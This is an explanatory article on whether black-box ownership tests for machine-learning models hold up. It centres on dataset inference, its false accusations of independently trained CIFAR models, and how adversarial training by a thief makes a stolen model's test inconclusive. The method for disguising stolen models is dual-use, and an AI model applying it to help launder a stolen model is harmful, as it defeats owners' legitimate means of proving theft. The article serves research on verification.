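# Can black-box ownership verification be reliable when the thief controls how the stolen model is trained?

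## What does a black-box ownership test decide, and what would make it reliable?

Black-box ownership verification tries to establish whether one machine-learning model derives from another, using only the suspect model's answers to inputs sent to it. Researchers first developed the methods for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and later extended them to large language models. The methods are usually used when someone suspects that a model has been stolen. Building a good model takes data, computing power and expert labour, and copying one avoids much of that expense.

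Some of these suspicions have become public disputes. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting capabilities from its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic acknowledges there that the practice is widespread and legitimate, since laboratories distil their own models to make cheaper versions. When Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in June, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese firm SenseTime, thought the accusations reflected anxiety about technological hegemony. Anthropic's figures measure traffic to its own service. They do not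 show what ended up in anyone else's model, which an ownership test would have to establish.

### Owner, thief and judge

The owner trained the original model and claims that another model, the suspect model, derives from it. The suspect model may be stolen, in which case the party holding it is a thief, who decides how to train it and serve it to users. Or it may be independent, meaning that its developer built it without the owner's model or private data. The judge is whoever has to decide between the two, such as a court.

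Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, 2023) surveyed 16 schemes for settling ownership disputes and found that they all follow the same basic procedure. The owner prepares a trigger set, a collection of secret inputs paired with the answers the owner's model gives. The owner then records the model and the trigger set in a timestamped cryptographic commitment, a code that makes any later alteration detectable. Most of the published schemes do not specify this step, but Liu and colleagues added it because false accusations are easier without it. In a dispute, the judge runs the trigger set through both models and counts how often each gives the expected answer. The judge needs only ordinary query access to the suspect model, and the check can be done without its holder noticing.

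An owner can often only query a suspect model, because companies commonly keep their models on their own servers and sell access to the answers through a programming interface, or API. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) gives this as the reason why marks hidden in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are of limited use. A court could order both sides to open their models, and *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) includes a version of its test designed for that situation, but an owner needs some grounds for going to court. The owner does have complete access to the original model. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the owner can analyse it without restriction, along with any number of openly published models for comparison, but can only query the suspect.

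Maini and colleagues think it is impossible to prevent model theft without making the model less accurate for paying customers, because a thief can disguise copying as normal use. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes ownership verification as a deterrent, meant to make theft provable on the assumption that someone will eventually steal the model.

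### What the thief can change

How much freedom a thief has depends on what the thief took. Maini and colleagues distinguish between stealing the training data, copying the model through queries, and stealing the model itself.

A thief who takes the private training data can train a new model from scratch and choose everything else about it, including its architecture (the arrangement of its layers), training objective, extra data and later fine-tuning. The thief may also use the stolen data to distil the owner's model. In every case, the new model has learned from the owner's examples.

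In model extraction, a thief without the training data or the weights sends inputs to the owner's service, records the answers and trains a copy on them. Maini and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, by having the owner's model label 500,000 unlabelled pictures from another source. The service may return a probability for every class or only the most likely class. A thief who gets the probabilities can keep only the top label, which makes the copy less similar to the original. The thief again chooses the architecture, the objective and any later fine-tuning, so the owner influences the copy only through the recorded answers.

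Weights can leak through an insider, or the owner may publish them for research and forbid commercial use. A thief who has the weights starts with an exact copy, which is the easiest case to detect as long as the thief keeps that copy more or less intact. But the thief can also train it further on new data (fine-tuning), delete connections (pruning), store the weights at lower precision (quantization) or average them with another model's (merging). A watermark is supposed to survive most of these changes, and *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) adds distillation to the list of changes that designers assume a thief can make. Distillation matters more than the others because, as Szyller and colleagues point out, someone who holds the weights and has enough data can distil the stolen model into a fresh one, and then has the same freedom as a thief who copied it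 through queries.

In all these cases the thief also controls what stands between the model and the person asking. With a language model, the thief can place hidden instructions before every question, use a search system to insert documents, or reword the question before the model receives it. The thief also sets how random the answers are. Yang and colleagues assume a thief who can do any of this and lacks only the owner's secret means of checking.

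### Watermarks, fingerprints and dataset inference

A watermark is behaviour that the owner plants in a model before releasing it. In a common design for classifiers, the owner collects pictures unrelated to the model's task, gives each a random wrong label, and trains the model on them together with the normal data. An independent model should match those labels only by chance. Planting a watermark tends to reduce accuracy somewhat, and *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) notes that no one can add one to a model that has already leaked. "Watermark" can also mean a mark in generated text that lets readers tell a machine wrote it, which is a different problem.

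To fingerprint a model, the owner leaves its training unchanged and searches the finished model for distinctive behaviour, such as a peculiar mistake on certain inputs, then checks whether the suspect model shares it. In work on language models, many authors also use "fingerprint" for planted behaviour. Yang and colleagues' method is a fingerprint in the narrower sense. They take text that the suspect model wrote, compute how probable each successive piece of it is under the owner's model and under several unrelated models, and check whether the resulting pattern is closest to the owner's.

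Dataset inference, introduced by Maini and colleagues, looks for traces of the private training data. A classifier's training examples tend to lie further than other examples from the points where its answer would change. This distance is called the prediction margin, and the test measures whether the suspect's margins are larger on the owner's private examples than on comparable public ones. The owner doesn't have to plant anything beforehand, and in principle the test covers every kind of theft, since even a copy made through queries retains some of what the original learned.

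### Two errors and one threshold

Each of these methods produces a number, and someone must decide how large it has to be to establish ownership. *ComMark* (2025), a watermark for image classifiers, confirms ownership if the share of expected answers exceeds a threshold fixed beforehand. The result is a false positive if an independent model exceeds the threshold and a false negative if a stolen model does not. False negatives include stolen models for which the official verdict is "inconclusive", as in dataset inference. The power of a test is the probability that it flags a stolen model.

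Suppose a trigger set has 20 inputs for a ten-class classifier. An independent model gives the expected answer to each input with probability 0.1. An imperfect stolen copy gives it with probability 0.4, but a more careful thief retrains the copy until that probability is 0.2. If the answers to different inputs are statistically independent, the binomial distribution gives the following rates.

| Expected answers needed for a verdict of "stolen" | False positive rate | Power against the plain copy | Power against the retrained copy |
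|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 13.3% | 98.4% | 58.9% |
| 6 or more | 1.1% | 87.4% | 19.6% |
| 8 or more | 0.04% | 58.4% | 3.2% |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 8 cuts false accusations from more than one in eight to about one in 2,400, but misses about two in five plain copies. The retraining lowers the test's power but doesn't affect its false positive rate, because independent models are unchanged. The owner can recover some of that power by testing more inputs. With 200 inputs and a threshold of 31, the false positive rate is again about 1% and the power against the retrained copy is above 95%. However, if the thief gets the match rate down to 0.1, no number of such inputs will help.

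A p-value applies the same reasoning to a single result. If the suspect gives 7 expected answers out of 20, the p-value is the probability that an independent model would give 7 or more, here 0.24%. A judge who says "stolen" only when the p-value is below some level α will wrongly accuse at most a fraction α of independent models. The p-value alone doesn't give the probability that this suspect is innocent, because that also depends on how common theft is among accused models.

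All of this arithmetic depends on the figure of 0.1, which the example assumes. In a real dispute, someone has to estimate how independent models behave, perhaps by training a few and scoring them. If that estimate is wrong, a tiny p-value can be worthless. Researchers often choose the threshold using a collection of models whose origin they know. Yang and colleagues set theirs so that the test wrongly flags 3% of the unrelated models in their collection. At that threshold, the test's power was 100% for models derived from Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, and 54% for those derived from Llama-3.1-8B. So even with the false positive rate fixed on the researchers' own collection, and with no thief adapting to the test, the method's power varied a great deal with the model it was protecting.

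### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Adversarial examples challenge the assumption that independent models match a trigger set only by chance. An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the model answers wrongly. Asokan's *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses* shows the classic case, in which a classifier labels a picture of a school bus as an ostrich after a faint pattern is added. Such inputs are attractive as fingerprints because they sit close to the boundary between two answers, and the exact position of that boundary differs from model to model.

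Unfortunately, an input made to fool one model often fools others that separate teams trained on separate data. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) used this to attack commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to faint patterns in ordinary pictures that predict the right class but that a small alteration can reverse. Different models learn the same patterns, so the same alteration misleads them all. In one experiment, the researchers altered each training picture slightly so that a standard model misclassified it, then relabelled the picture with that wrong class. To a person, the pictures all looked mislabelled, but a new model trained on them did well on normal, correctly labelled pictures, which it could only have done if the faint patterns carried real information.

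Transfer of this kind can cause false positives in an ownership test. The risk is smaller when the test requires one particular wrong answer. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports that examples meant to cause any error transfer easily, while those aimed at a chosen wrong class rarely make another model predict that class.

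Adversarial training is the standard defence against such inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{(x,\,y)} \Big[\, \max_{\delta \in A}\, \ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and 𝔼 is the average over such pairs; f is the model with weights w, and ℓ is the loss, which is large when the model answers badly. The set A contains the permitted alterations δ, such as those that change no pixel by more than a small amount. The inner maximisation finds the alteration that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the model still answers correctly. In practice, the trainer approximates the inner step by repeatedly changing the input slightly in the direction that raises the loss,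 bringing the alteration back into A whenever it leaves, and then trains on the result with the correct label.

Mądry and colleagues needed considerably larger networks for adversarial training than ordinary training requires, and their best CIFAR-10 model still classified only 46% of pictures correctly under the strongest attack they tried. But a thief needs only control over training to use the method, and an honest developer may well use it for security, so finding it in a suspect model proves little. It also discourages a model from relying on the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe, and it changes the margins that dataset inference measures. Szyller and colleagues observe that a thief who took the data or copied the model through queries can use adversarial training, and that a thief with the weights can do so through distillation.

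### The standard

A black-box ownership test is reliable if its false positive rate is known and low, and its power stays high against a thief who knows the method. *Holmes* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) requires a test to recognise a stolen model whatever technique the thief used, and to leave independently trained models alone. The false positive rate has to hold for independent models in general, including those trained on very similar data, because a rate measured on a handful of models is of little use to a developer whose model was not among them. We can reasonably assume that the thief cannot see the owner's trigger set, but the thief may know how the test works and train the stolen model to evade it.

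## How does dataset inference work, and why has it accused independent models?

Dataset inference relies on a classifier having slightly larger prediction margins on its training pictures than on similar pictures outside its training set. For any single picture, this difference is too small to distinguish from the variation between pictures, some of which are easier to classify than others. Maini and colleagues therefore average the difference over many pictures. Only the owner can do this, because only the owner knows which pictures the original model trained on.

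### From pictures to a p-value

The owner starts with a private set of labelled pictures that was used to train the original model, and a public set of the same kind of pictures that was not. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the private set was the official training set of 50,000 pictures, and the public set was the official test set of 10,000.

The owner then has to measure prediction margins on a model that returns only answers, which Maini and colleagues do with a procedure they call Blind Walk. The owner picks a random direction and keeps adding the same small change to a picture's pixels until the model's answer changes, or gives up after 50 steps. The distance covered is a rough estimate of the margin in that direction. The owner repeats this walk 30 times for each picture, ten times with each of three kinds of random noise, to get a list of 30 distances. For 100 pictures this takes fewer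 than 30,000 queries, or about ten per walk. Maini and colleagues found that ten walks per picture were usually enough.

When the judge can see the suspect's weights, dataset inference instead searches for the nearest point where the model's answer changes. Blind Walk generally worked better, even though it uses less information. The paper's explanation is that training pictures also have adversarial examples close by, so the distance to the nearest change of answer is a poor guide to how far a picture can move in most directions before the answer changes.

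A regressor, in this case a small two-layer neural network, turns each list of 30 distances into a single score. The owner trains it on distances measured on the original model, so that private pictures get low scores and public pictures get high ones. The owner does not use the suspect model at this stage.

To test a suspect model, the owner takes equal numbers of private and public pictures, sometimes only ten of each, repeats the walks on the suspect and feeds the distances to the regressor. Δμ is the mean score of the public pictures minus the mean score of the private ones, and it should be clearly positive for a model that learned from the private pictures. A one-sided t-test compares Δμ with the scatter of the scores around their means and gives a p-value. If the p-value is below the chosen α, the verdict is "stolen"; otherwise it is "inconclusive". The owner repeats the draw 100 times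 and combines the p-values using their harmonic mean.

With ten pictures of each kind from CIFAR-10, an exact copy of the original model gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴², a fine-tuned copy 10⁻²⁷, and a model of another architecture trained on the private data 10⁻¹⁰. Copies made through queries gave about 10⁻⁴. The hardest case, a copy distilled from the stolen weights using only synthetic pictures, gave 10⁻². On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, copies made through queries gave about 0.1, which is inconclusive at ten pictures.

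These tiny p-values shouldn't be taken literally. The harmonic mean depends mostly on the smallest values it combines. For example, one p-value of 10⁻¹⁰ combined with 99 p-values of 1 gives 10⁻⁸. The t-test also produces such extreme values only because it assumes that the scores follow a bell curve. A test that relied only on randomly dividing the 20 pictures into two groups of ten could never give a single draw a p-value below one in 184,756, the number of possible divisions. An exponent of −42 means that the scores separated very clearly, but Δμ is a better measure of how far apart they were.

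Maini and colleagues also tested one independent model on each of these two datasets as a control. The p-values were 0.675 for CIFAR-10 and about 1 for CIFAR-100, so the test accused neither. But one control per dataset can't establish a false positive rate of 1%, and the way these controls were trained also matters.

### The margin gap in a linear model

Maini and colleagues support the method with a mathematical model simple enough to solve by hand. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input in two parts. The first part is x₁ = yu, where u is a fixed vector, so it reveals the label. The second part, x₂, is noise made up of D random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², unrelated to the label. A linear classifier computes f(x) = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ and predicts the label from the sign of f(x).

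Training starts with all weights at zero, goes through the m training examples once, and adds y times the input to the weights each time. The final weights are

$$w_1 = m\,u, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\, x_2^{(i)}.$$

The noise of every training example thus remains in w₂. The prediction margin of an example is its label times the classifier's output:

$$y f(x) = m\lVert u\rVert^2 + y\, w_2\cdot x_2 .$$

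For a new example, the noise x₂ has nothing to do with w₂, so the second term averages zero. For training example j, that same noise is one of the terms in w₂, which gives

$$y_j\, w_2\cdot x_2^{(j)} = \lVert x_2^{(j)}\rVert^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} y_i y_j\, x_2^{(i)}\cdot x_2^{(j)} .$$

The first term on the right is a sum of D squares, each averaging σ², and the remaining sum averages zero. Training examples therefore have a larger margin than new ones, on average, by

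$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[y f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[y f(x)] = D\sigma^2 .$$

The remaining sum averages zero, and its standard deviation across examples is about √(mD)σ², which is √(m/D) times the gap. Maini and colleagues take m = 50,000 and D = 900, so the standard deviation is more than seven times the gap, and someone guessing whether a single picture was in the training set would be right only about 53% of the time. Averaging over all 50,000 private examples and as many public ones shrinks the standard deviation to √(2D)σ². The gap is then about 21 standard deviations, and a threshold halfway between zero and Dσ² gives the wrong verdict with probability around 10⁻²⁶.

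### How many private pictures would the owner have to use?

That calculation uses every private example. In practice, an owner wants to use a few dozen at most, because each query reveals a private picture to whoever runs the suspect model. Szyller and colleagues therefore redid the calculation for k private and k public examples, in an analysis whose final version appeared in June 2023.

An independent model has different noise in its weights, so its true gap is zero. With only k examples of each kind, the measured gap still varies around zero with a standard deviation of √(2mD/k)σ². The test wrongly accuses the model whenever the measured gap exceeds the threshold of Dσ²/2:

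$$P(\text{false positive}) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{D\sigma^2/2}{\sqrt{2mD/k}\;\sigma^2}\right) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{kD}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\right).$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. (One version of the paper loses the 2 in front of the root and so gives 0.159 for 10,000 examples, where the formula above gives 0.31.)

For m = 50,000 and D = 10, the false positive probability is 0.49 with ten private examples, 0.31 with 10,000, and 0.13 when the owner reveals the entire training set. The threshold lies midway between the average for independent models and the average for stolen ones, so in this approximation the test is as likely to miss a stolen model as to flag an independent one. At k = 10, it does little better than chance. The last column of the table shows how much power would remain with a stricter threshold that flags only 1% of independent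 models.

| Private examples used | Each error at the midway threshold | Power if the false positive rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 31% | 9% |
| 50,000 (all) | 13% | 46% |

The practical test doesn't use the midway threshold either. Its t-test compares the measured gap with the scatter, so it requires a larger gap when there are fewer pictures. Applied to the linear model, it would keep the false positive rate at α for any k and return an inconclusive result for most stolen models. As the theorem shows, a handful of examples carries very little information in this setting. This lowers the test's power, but it leads to false accusations only if the owner uses the midway threshold.

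A larger D would help, since the gap grows faster than the scatter. Szyller and colleagues object that noise also harms the classifier. A new example gets the right answer when the signal, m‖u‖², outweighs noise with a standard deviation of √(mD)σ², so the model's accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{m}\,\lVert u\rVert^2}{\sigma^2\sqrt{D}}\right) \le \Phi\!\left(\frac{10}{\sqrt{D}}\right).$$

The inequality holds under their assumptions about signal and noise, which keep √m‖u‖²/σ² at or below 10. Accuracy can then reach 99.9% at D = 10, but at most 84% at D = 100 and 63% at D = 900 (the value in Maini and colleagues' example), compared with 50% for guessing.

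This argument depends entirely on the cap of 10. The vector u appears in neither the margin gap nor the false positive formula, so a stronger signal would make the model accurate without affecting the ownership test. For instance, if ‖u‖² and σ² are both 1, a model with D = 900 and 50,000 training examples is almost perfectly accurate. The objection to small samples is more robust because it doesn't depend on the accuracy bound. Even with D = 900 and 50 private examples, the false positive and false negative rates at the midway threshold are each about 37%.

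The linear model is weak evidence for either side, though, because it describes real networks poorly. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Even if all of them were noise in the linear model's sense, ten private examples would produce a gap of only about half a standard error, which is too small to detect. Yet Maini and colleagues' test separated stolen copies from independent models with ten pictures. They had expected this kind of difference between real networks and the linear model, since networks with many parameters memorise more than a linear classifier does.

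### The theorem for deeper networks

Szyller and colleagues also prove a theorem about two multi-layer networks of the same architecture, one trained on the owner's data and the other on independent data from the same distribution. With a probability of at least one half, the networks' average margins differ by no more than some amount ε. From this they conclude that dataset inference produces false positives with at least that probability.

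The proof treats each trained network as a copy of a common reference network with a small random change to its weights. An existing bound limits how far such a change can move the network's outputs. The bound holds for each network with probability at least 1/√2, and so for both with probability at least 1/2. If both networks' outputs are within ε/2 of the reference network's, they are within ε of each other.

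The theorem shows that the two networks' margins are close, which doesn't imply false positives. Dataset inference tests a single suspect model by comparing its margins on private and public pictures. If two networks have average margins within ε of each other on both collections, their gaps between private and public pictures differ by at most 2ε. The independent network has seen neither collection, so if both come from the same distribution, its gap averages zero. The gap on the owner's model is then at most 2ε. When ε is small, there is little gap to detect even in an exact copy, so the likely error is a false negative. Almost any result is possible if ε is large. Close margins lead to a false accusation only if the independent network already has a gap, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one.

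The theorem also may not capture memorisation at all, because a random change to the weights doesn't depend on the training pictures, and dataset inference tests for that dependence. In addition, ε contains the product of the sizes of all the network's layers, which can be very large, and Szyller and colleagues don't calculate ε for the networks in their experiments.

### Independent models that failed

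The experimental evidence against dataset inference is much stronger than the theoretical argument. In each of the main experiments, researchers randomly split one dataset between an owner and an innocent developer, then ran the test on the developer's model.

Szyller and Asokan reported in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (July 2022) that dataset inference had wrongly flagged an independent model as stolen. They split CIFAR-10 into two halves with no pictures in common and trained one model on each. Dataset inference produced a p-value of 10⁻²³ for the owner's model and 10⁻¹² for the independent one, both far below their cut-off of 10⁻³.

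*MOVE* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, August 2022) described a similar experiment in which the two parties used different architectures. One trained a VGG and the other a ResNet, two common designs for image classifiers. The researchers tested whether each model would be flagged as stolen from the other, and added a third model trained on one half of the data with random noise added to the pictures. Dataset inference wrongly flagged all three innocent models as stolen, with p-values between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁷. Li and colleagues were introducing a rival method and had an interest in the result, but their experiment rules out a shared architecture as the explanation for the false accusations.

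Szyller and colleagues ran the most detailed version, using Maini and colleagues' code and changing only how the data were divided. They gave 25,000 of the CIFAR-10 training pictures to the owner and the other 25,000 to an independent developer. The official test set still served as the public collection. They did the same with CIFAR-100 and repeated everything five times. The table gives the average results when verification used ten private pictures.

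| Model under test | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 Δμ | CIFAR-10 p-value | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 Δμ | CIFAR-100 p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's model | 87% | 1.62 | about 10⁻¹⁸ | 65% | 1.80 | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| Independent model | 87% | 1.14 | about 10⁻⁸ | 66% | 0.32 | about 10⁻² |
| Control trained on the public pictures | 64% | −0.29 | 0.46 | 51% | −0.37 | 0.67 |

On CIFAR-10, the independent model showed 70% of the gap that the owner's model did. On CIFAR-100 it showed only 18%, and a judge would call it stolen with a 5% cut-off but not with Szyller and Asokan's 0.1% cut-off. Confidence in the accusation also rose as Szyller and colleagues used more private pictures, up to 100.

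The bottom row helps explain why the original paper missed the problem. Szyller and colleagues point out that the original control model had trained on the same public pictures that the owner used to train the regressor, and they suspect that this made the test look better than it was. A more direct reason to distrust that control is that a model trained on the public pictures should have larger margins on them than on the private ones, which pushes Δμ below zero and away from an accusation. The negative values in the table fit this, as do the −0.40 and −1.79 that Maini and colleagues reported for their controls. An independent developer's model would normally have trained on neither collection, so it would not have this protection.

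Szyller and colleagues tried two ways to fix the false positives on CIFAR-10. In case the regressor was overfitted to the public pictures, they added an equal number of the independent developer's pictures to its training data. Δμ for the independent model fell from 1.14 to 0.83, but the p-value was still about 10⁻¹¹. They then replaced the regressor's two layers with four, in case it was too simple, but the p-value rose only to about 10⁻⁷. They leave the false positives as an open problem.

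Zhu and colleagues tested dataset inference again in July 2025. They took a VGG and a ResNet already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned them on separate data. The test identified the ResNet as stolen from the VGG, and two versions of the VGG as stolen from the ResNet. The problem therefore also occurs with fine-tuned models, although these were less independent than the models in the earlier experiments because both starting networks had learned from ImageNet.

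### What was the regressor detecting?

These results are strange because the independent model in Szyller and colleagues' experiment had seen neither the owner's half of the CIFAR-10 training set nor the official test set. It was trained on the other half. If the owner's half and the test set were random samples from the same source, the model's scores on private and public pictures would have the same distribution. Δμ would then average zero, and the t-test would wrongly flag the model at a rate of roughly α. This would hold for any architecture and even for a badly trained regressor, which would reduce the test's power but couldn't create a systematic difference between the two samples.

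So a Δμ of 1.14 suggests that the private and public pictures differed in some way that affected a model trained on neither. The owner trains the regressor to separate the two collections using anything in the distances that helps. This can include memorisation by the owner's model, but also differences that arise because the private pictures are easier or were prepared differently. Unlike memorisation, those differences can show up in an innocent model.

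This would also explain why using more pictures increased the confidence of the accusation. Suppose the private pictures score a fifth of a standard deviation lower than the public ones on every independent model, for reasons unrelated to training. At α = 1%, a test with ten pictures of each kind would wrongly accuse about 3% of independent models. With 100 of each it would accuse about 18%, and with 1,000 of each about 98%. In the linear theorem, by contrast, more private examples make false positives rarer. The experiment and the theory therefore seem to describe different failures, although Szyller and colleagues present their experiment as confirming their theory.

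Li and colleagues offer another explanation, that models trained on similar data learn similar features, so an independent model resembles the owner's. This is probably true, but it can't fully explain the false positives. If the private and public pictures come from the same distribution, shared features should help an independent model equally on both. A false positive also requires some difference between the two collections.

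One experiment in the original paper supports this reading. Maini and colleagues used SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. They treated its "train" part as private and its "test" part as public, and trained a suspect only on the third part, "extra". This suspect had seen neither the private nor the public data, so it was a fairer control than the CIFAR ones. Dataset inference did not accuse it (Δμ = −0.17, p = 0.31), and using more pictures made an accusation less likely. This is only one dataset, but it shows that the method doesn't accuse every model trained on similar data.

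It is unclear what differed in CIFAR-10. A slight difference in subject matter between the official training and test sets seems too small to produce 70% of the owner's gap. Near-duplicate pictures in the two halves would give the independent model some indirect knowledge of the owner's pictures, but they would have to be very common to have such a large effect. A difference in preparation could affect every picture. Training code often shifts and mirrors training pictures at random while leaving test pictures alone, and if the margins were measured using such code, the regressor could detect those changes. This is a guess, and it would also have to account for the much smaller gap on CIFAR-100. The failed repairs don't rule it out, because they changed only the regressor and left any difference between the pictures in place.

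To help settle the matter, the researchers could randomly split the official training set into a private part, a public part and a part for the independent developer, and prepare all the pictures identically. If the false positives disappeared, the comparison pictures were the cause. If they persisted at a rate well above α, something would be wrong with the procedure or its p-values. Szyller and colleagues always used the official test set as the public collection, so their results can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

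### What this means for an accused developer

Maini and colleagues promise a false positive rate below α, but this holds only if independent models score private and public pictures alike. That condition is harder to meet in real disputes than on CIFAR, because an owner's private pictures may come from particular customers, cameras or hospitals, while the public ones come from wherever the owner could find some. Szyller and colleagues note that owners are likely to run the black-box test first to decide whether a lawsuit is worth its cost. A false positive caused by the owner's choice of comparison pictures could therefore start an expensive case against an independent developer.

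They conclude that dataset inference suits only owners whose data have a "definitively unique distribution", and doubt that many owners can show this. Two companies modelling the same narrow field may have very similar data, and so may two customers who buy synthetic data from the same vendor. However, if the comparison pictures are the real problem, uniqueness is neither necessary nor sufficient. The test could err in either direction when an owner compares unusual private data with ordinary public pictures, but it can be sound even for ordinary data if the comparison pictures come from the same source as the private ones.

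Actual overlap between two developers' data is a separate problem. In the SVHN experiment, Maini and colleagues also added 30% of the owner's private pictures to the suspect's training data, and ten pictures were then enough for a p-value of 0.008. The test correctly detected that the suspect had learned from those pictures, but it doesn't show how the suspect's developer got them. If both parties bought the same pictures from a vendor, the data were never private to the owner, and a low p-value is not evidence of theft.

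A fairly simple way to fix the comparison itself is to set aside a random part of the private data before training and use it in place of the public pictures. A model trained on neither part should then score the two similarly, wherever its own training data came from. The owner gives up some training data, and the judge needs evidence that the split was random, because an owner who put the easier pictures in the training part could make an innocent model look stolen.

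## How does adversarial training hide a stolen model from dataset inference?

A thief who trains the stolen model influences how far each picture lies from the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. If the thief can make the owner's private pictures and comparable public ones lie at similar distances from it, dataset inference will be "inconclusive". Szyller and Asokan suspected that adversarial training might do this, because it moves the boundary around every training picture. Szyller and colleagues later tried adversarial training on a stolen model.

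Adversarial training can hide the theft only if it increases the margins of new pictures by about as much as those of the training pictures. It pushes the boundary away from the training pictures, and *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) treats larger margins as a common feature of adversarial training techniques. If only the margins of the training pictures grew, the gap between private and public pictures would widen and the theft would be easier to detect.

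Whether adversarial training hides a stolen model may depend on the direction in which margins are measured. Blind Walk, the black-box procedure, estimates a picture's margin (its distance from the model's decision boundary) by moving the picture in random directions. An adversarially trained model has learned to ignore small alterations, so it should also tolerate more random noise, probably on new pictures as well as training pictures, because it relies less on the faint patterns that noise disturbs. Someone who searches for the worst direction might still find a large difference between new and training pictures. Adversarial training could therefore close the gap that Blind Walk measures while widening the gap in the worst direction.

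### A disguised model on CIFAR

Szyller and colleagues gave their thief the owner's entire private training set. The thief also used the owner's architecture and training settings, which should make the two models as similar as possible and the theft hard to hide. The only difference was that the thief replaced every training picture with an adversarial version, changing each colour value by at most 10/255 (about 4%) of its full range.

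They then ran dataset inference with ten private pictures and repeated the experiment five times. The table shows the averages. Δμ is again the gap between public and private scores.

| Model under test | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 Δμ | CIFAR-10 p-value | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 Δμ | CIFAR-100 p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's model | 92% | 1.59 | about 10⁻²¹ | 73% | 1.58 | about 10⁻³¹ |
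| Stolen model, adversarially trained | 86% | 0.12 | 0.15 | 60% | 0.11 | 0.43 |

Adversarial training removed more than 90% of the gap on both datasets. The resulting p-values were 0.15 and 0.43, so a judge would have no grounds for calling either model stolen.

These gaps are also smaller than those the same researchers found for independent models, which were 1.14 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on CIFAR-100. A threshold low enough to catch the disguised models would therefore have flagged the independent ones too. The comparison is not exact, because in the earlier experiment the owner had trained on only half the data and the researchers used a different regressor. But on CIFAR-10 the independent model's gap was more than nine times as large, and a change of regressor seems unlikely to explain all of that.

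Szyller and colleagues tested only a thief who had taken the training data. They expect adversarial training to also hide a model copied through queries, which is plausible because such copies gave a much weaker signal even without it. Their findings don't apply to a thief who took only the weights and lacks the data to distil the stolen model into a new one.

They also examined only the black-box version of the test. The white-box version, in which the judge can see the model's weights, might give a different result.

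### Longer walks did not help

An owner who suspects adversarial training could try adding more noise. Blind Walk normally stops after 50 steps, and if a robust model still classifies a picture correctly at that point, the recorded distance is too short. Differences between private and public pictures might appear only at larger distances.

Szyller and colleagues tested this with limits of 25, 50, 100 and 200 steps. The average noise added rose from 10% of a colour value's full range at 25 steps to 38% at 200. Even the usual 50 steps added 12%, about three times the alteration the thief had trained against.

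| Maximum steps | CIFAR-10 Δμ | CIFAR-10 p-value | CIFAR-100 Δμ | CIFAR-100 p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

The gap hardly changed, and the p-values show no trend. Longer walks help only if the private pictures withstand the extra noise better than the public ones, which these results don't show. The extra noise also made the test less steady on innocent models. For the CIFAR-10 control model, which had trained on the public pictures, going from 50 to 100 steps moved Δμ from −0.29 to −0.19 and made it vary more between runs. The CIFAR-100 control moved slightly the other way, further from an accusation.

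These results don't rule out another possible explanation, that the regressor fails on distances unlike those it was trained on. The owner trains it on distances measured on the original model, and an adversarially trained model may produce distances well outside that range. The regressor could then give almost every picture a similar score even if the distances still differed. To check, the owner could adversarially train a second model on the private data, train a new regressor on its distances and test the suspect again. If Δμ recovered, the first regressor would have failed even though the difference in margins remained. Szyller and colleagues changed only the length of the walk, so they did not test this.

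### A stolen model that the test still caught

Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks*. They also adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on a stolen copy of CIFAR-10, but ran dataset inference with 100 private and 100 public pictures. The p-value was about 0.0001, far below their cut-off of 0.01.

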